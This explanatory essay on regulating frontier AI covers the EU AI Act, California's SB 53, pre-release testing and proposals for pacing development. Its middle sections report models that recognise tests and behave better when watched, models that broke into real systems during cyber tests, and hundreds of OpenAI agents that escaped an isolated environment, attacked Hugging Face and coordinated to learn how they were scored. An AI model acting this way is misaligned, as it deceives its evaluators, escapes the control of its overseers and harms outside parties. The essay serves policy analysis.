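The AI Act regulates these models separately from the products built on them. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

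Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce these risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

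A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, the provider writes a framework that sets levels of risk and the provider's response to each. It then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the EU's AI Office a report, normally by the time of release. The provider should also let independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or unless it cannot find qualified evaluators.

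The Code also covers how a provider is organised, much as Article 17 does for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

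This is still self-certification, because the provider decides whether its own model is safe enough. But unlike the file on a CV tool, the report goes to the AI Office without a request. Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test models itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. EUbusiness reports that the office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

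These powers are useful only if the office can check what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Many of the companies' employees and outside evaluators could already confirm or contradict such claims, so the whistleblower channel may be the easiest place to start.

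### California's SB 53 and the government testers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on public disclosure. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500m. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. They must also submit summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally, which a check at release would miss.

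California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation. But the law does not require a model to pass any test, and the state cannot use it to block a release.

Anthropic supported SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the choice to start with transparency. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and disclosure is a reasonable response to it if lawmakers use what they learn.

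The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. These government institutes have security clearances and weapons expertise that few private evaluators can match. But the agreements do not let them stop a release, and developers can decide how much access and time to give them.

### What testing has caught

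Testing has exposed serious faults that developers could fix. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using. An attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre had early access to the agent but found the flaws in the released version, so outside testing was still useful after release.

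Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was becoming harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This may not stop a determined attacker, but far fewer people have the skill and patience to work that long.

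In 2026 Anthropic found in testing that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit serious software flaws, so it at first offered the model only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Amodei calls the model proof that AI is now a tool of national and global strategic consequence. The restriction depended on the developer, since no law would have stopped Anthropic from selling the model to everyone.

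### Models that recognise a test

A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Much more capable models have been released since.

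A model that recognises a test can behave differently because of it. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that the more aware the models they tested were of being tested, the fewer covert actions they took, such as secretly breaking a rule. A low rate of misconduct in a test may therefore understate the rate in real use.

Signs that a model recognizes it is being tested have already limited what outside evaluators can conclude. Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

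Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by making them more realistic or using records of real tasks. They can also suppress the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic suppressed some of these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misconduct rose in some cases. This method gives evaluators a better estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, but it requires access to the model's internals and assumes that they have found the right signals.

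A model can also be dangerous when it mistakes real systems for part of a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

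### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Many developers use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A threshold has to be low enough to give the company time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and the company sets its threshold at 40%. If each new version gains five points, the company gets about four versions' warning. If one version jumps from 35% to 65%, it passes both levels at once, and the company has had no time to prepare.

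In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Testing more often during training makes the jumps between tests smaller, but it does not help with gains that come after release, when users find better tools or instructions for an unchanged model. A test shows what a model did with the help its testers gave it, which may be less than it can do.

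A company can allow for this by lowering its alarm threshold, though this will cause more false alarms. It can also prepare the safeguards before it knows whether it needs them. The size of the margin should depend on how bad the harm would be, including the harm to people outside the company.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. Hundreds of its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

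Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or the availability of its service. The damage was limited, but OpenAI deserves little credit for that. According to a Reuters report summarised in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

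Certification before sale would have come too late. An authority deciding whether to certify the model would also have wanted to know how well it could hack, and would probably have required a test like this one. Mandatory testing therefore creates its own hazard. Laboratories must show that they can contain dangerous viruses before studying them, and developers could face a similar requirement before testing what an AI agent can attack.

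### The response after the break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring it. Securing the answers would not have prevented behavior with that motive.

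An investigation like this can explain a failure that nobody had thought to test for, in this case hundreds of agents working together. But METR depended on OpenAI for access and could only recommend changes, not order them.

State officials had more power. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird joined a coalition that accused OpenAI of running the test without reasonable controls. Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

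California's inquiry has already produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

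California's lawsuit relies on general laws, claiming that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and that the company's practices are a public nuisance. SB 53 may not fit the break-in well, because most of its categories of critical incident require death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether it applies to this test.

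California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the competition law. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter more than the penalties.

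The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. According to Uuk, it also wants to know about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. Its authority over the test is less clear, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

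By late August, before any court had acted, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. But four months after the break-in, no authority had publicly imposed a binding order on the company. California had been able to suspend Cruise's permits, but OpenAI had not needed a permit to run its test, so there was none to suspend.

### From a licence to a speed limit

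In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early case for stronger regulatory powers, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and ways to enforce compliance, which might include licences for deploying or even developing a frontier model. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and help established companies.

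Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but Congress did not create one. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a system modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release because of these risks. Private evaluators could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. They would then be much like notified bodies, and legislators would have to decide who chooses and pays them. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that legislators should also decide which tests the government must do itself.

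The November plan goes further, because it starts before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises how they would work for companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
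- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
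- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. It calls these steps experiments, so it can drop them. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed that labs prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

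### Gates at training, internal use and release

An authority can check a model at three points, and it knows something different at each.

| Gate | What a check could prevent | What the assessor cannot yet know | Effect on a case like Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A company building a model it cannot secure or control | What the finished model will be able to do | Could require secure test facilities in advance |
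| Before internal use | Escapes, sabotage, and an unsafe model helping to build the next one | How millions of users will behave | Could stop the test until someone has checked the isolation |
| Before release | Misuse by customers, and publication of a model that nobody can recall | Which tools and tasks users will add | Too late |

A check before training has to rely on forecasts based on smaller models, so it is better suited to judging the company's security and emergency plans than the model's abilities. A check before release can draw on the most evidence, and for downloadable models it is the last check that can prevent harm.

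The gap between a model's first internal use and its release matters more now that companies use their own models for research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warned in April 2025 that companies might be strongly motivated to automate their work in this way. A model used for research can do damage inside the company, or influence its successor, months before a customer sees it. But an assessor has to run a model to check it for internal use, and running it is itself an internal use. The first check should therefore be of the test environment, and the company should begin with the least dangerous tests.

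Waiting also slows development. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and uses each one to help build the next. If all work stopped for 75 days between models, the company would produce about 1.4 models a year instead of two. With a 14-day wait, it would produce nearly 1.9. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's rule still allows safety and security work with the new one.

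### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Sacks had already objected to an Anthropic-written bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, saying it would eventually cover startups.

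Sacks has a point about that threshold. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about seven million hours to perform 10²⁵. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $14m, which a well-funded startup can afford. Legislators could add a revenue test, as California did, or raise the threshold. But better training methods let developers build stronger models with less computing, so a higher threshold would miss more of the models that matter. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones people can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule based on tested capabilities would address both concerns better, though someone would have to run a cheap first test to find out which models it covers.

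Sacks would rely on product liability instead. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. He also told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede liability, or an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also questioned METR's independence. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

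The November plan addresses part of this. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey the new law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient. Shavell's analysis supports this view for the largest risks, since no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Voluntary restraint is also hard to sustain when, by Amodei's account, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

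Others distrust the proposal because of who is making it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A law could reduce this problem if officials set the limits and companies could not choose their evaluators. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make outside testing a bad idea.

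Officials could also abuse a power to block models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. The government can therefore already restrict models without publishing the criteria a company would need to challenge the decision. Amodei's June plan would limit the blocking power to the four named risks and add protection against political favouritism.

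*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to put it into practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if experts do not develop a better one first. A waiting period, for example, needs a definition of a "significantly more capable" model, because a developer could otherwise describe each new version as a small improvement. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The main new American commitment was an accord, signed by the labs at the White House in September, in which they agreed to police themselves.
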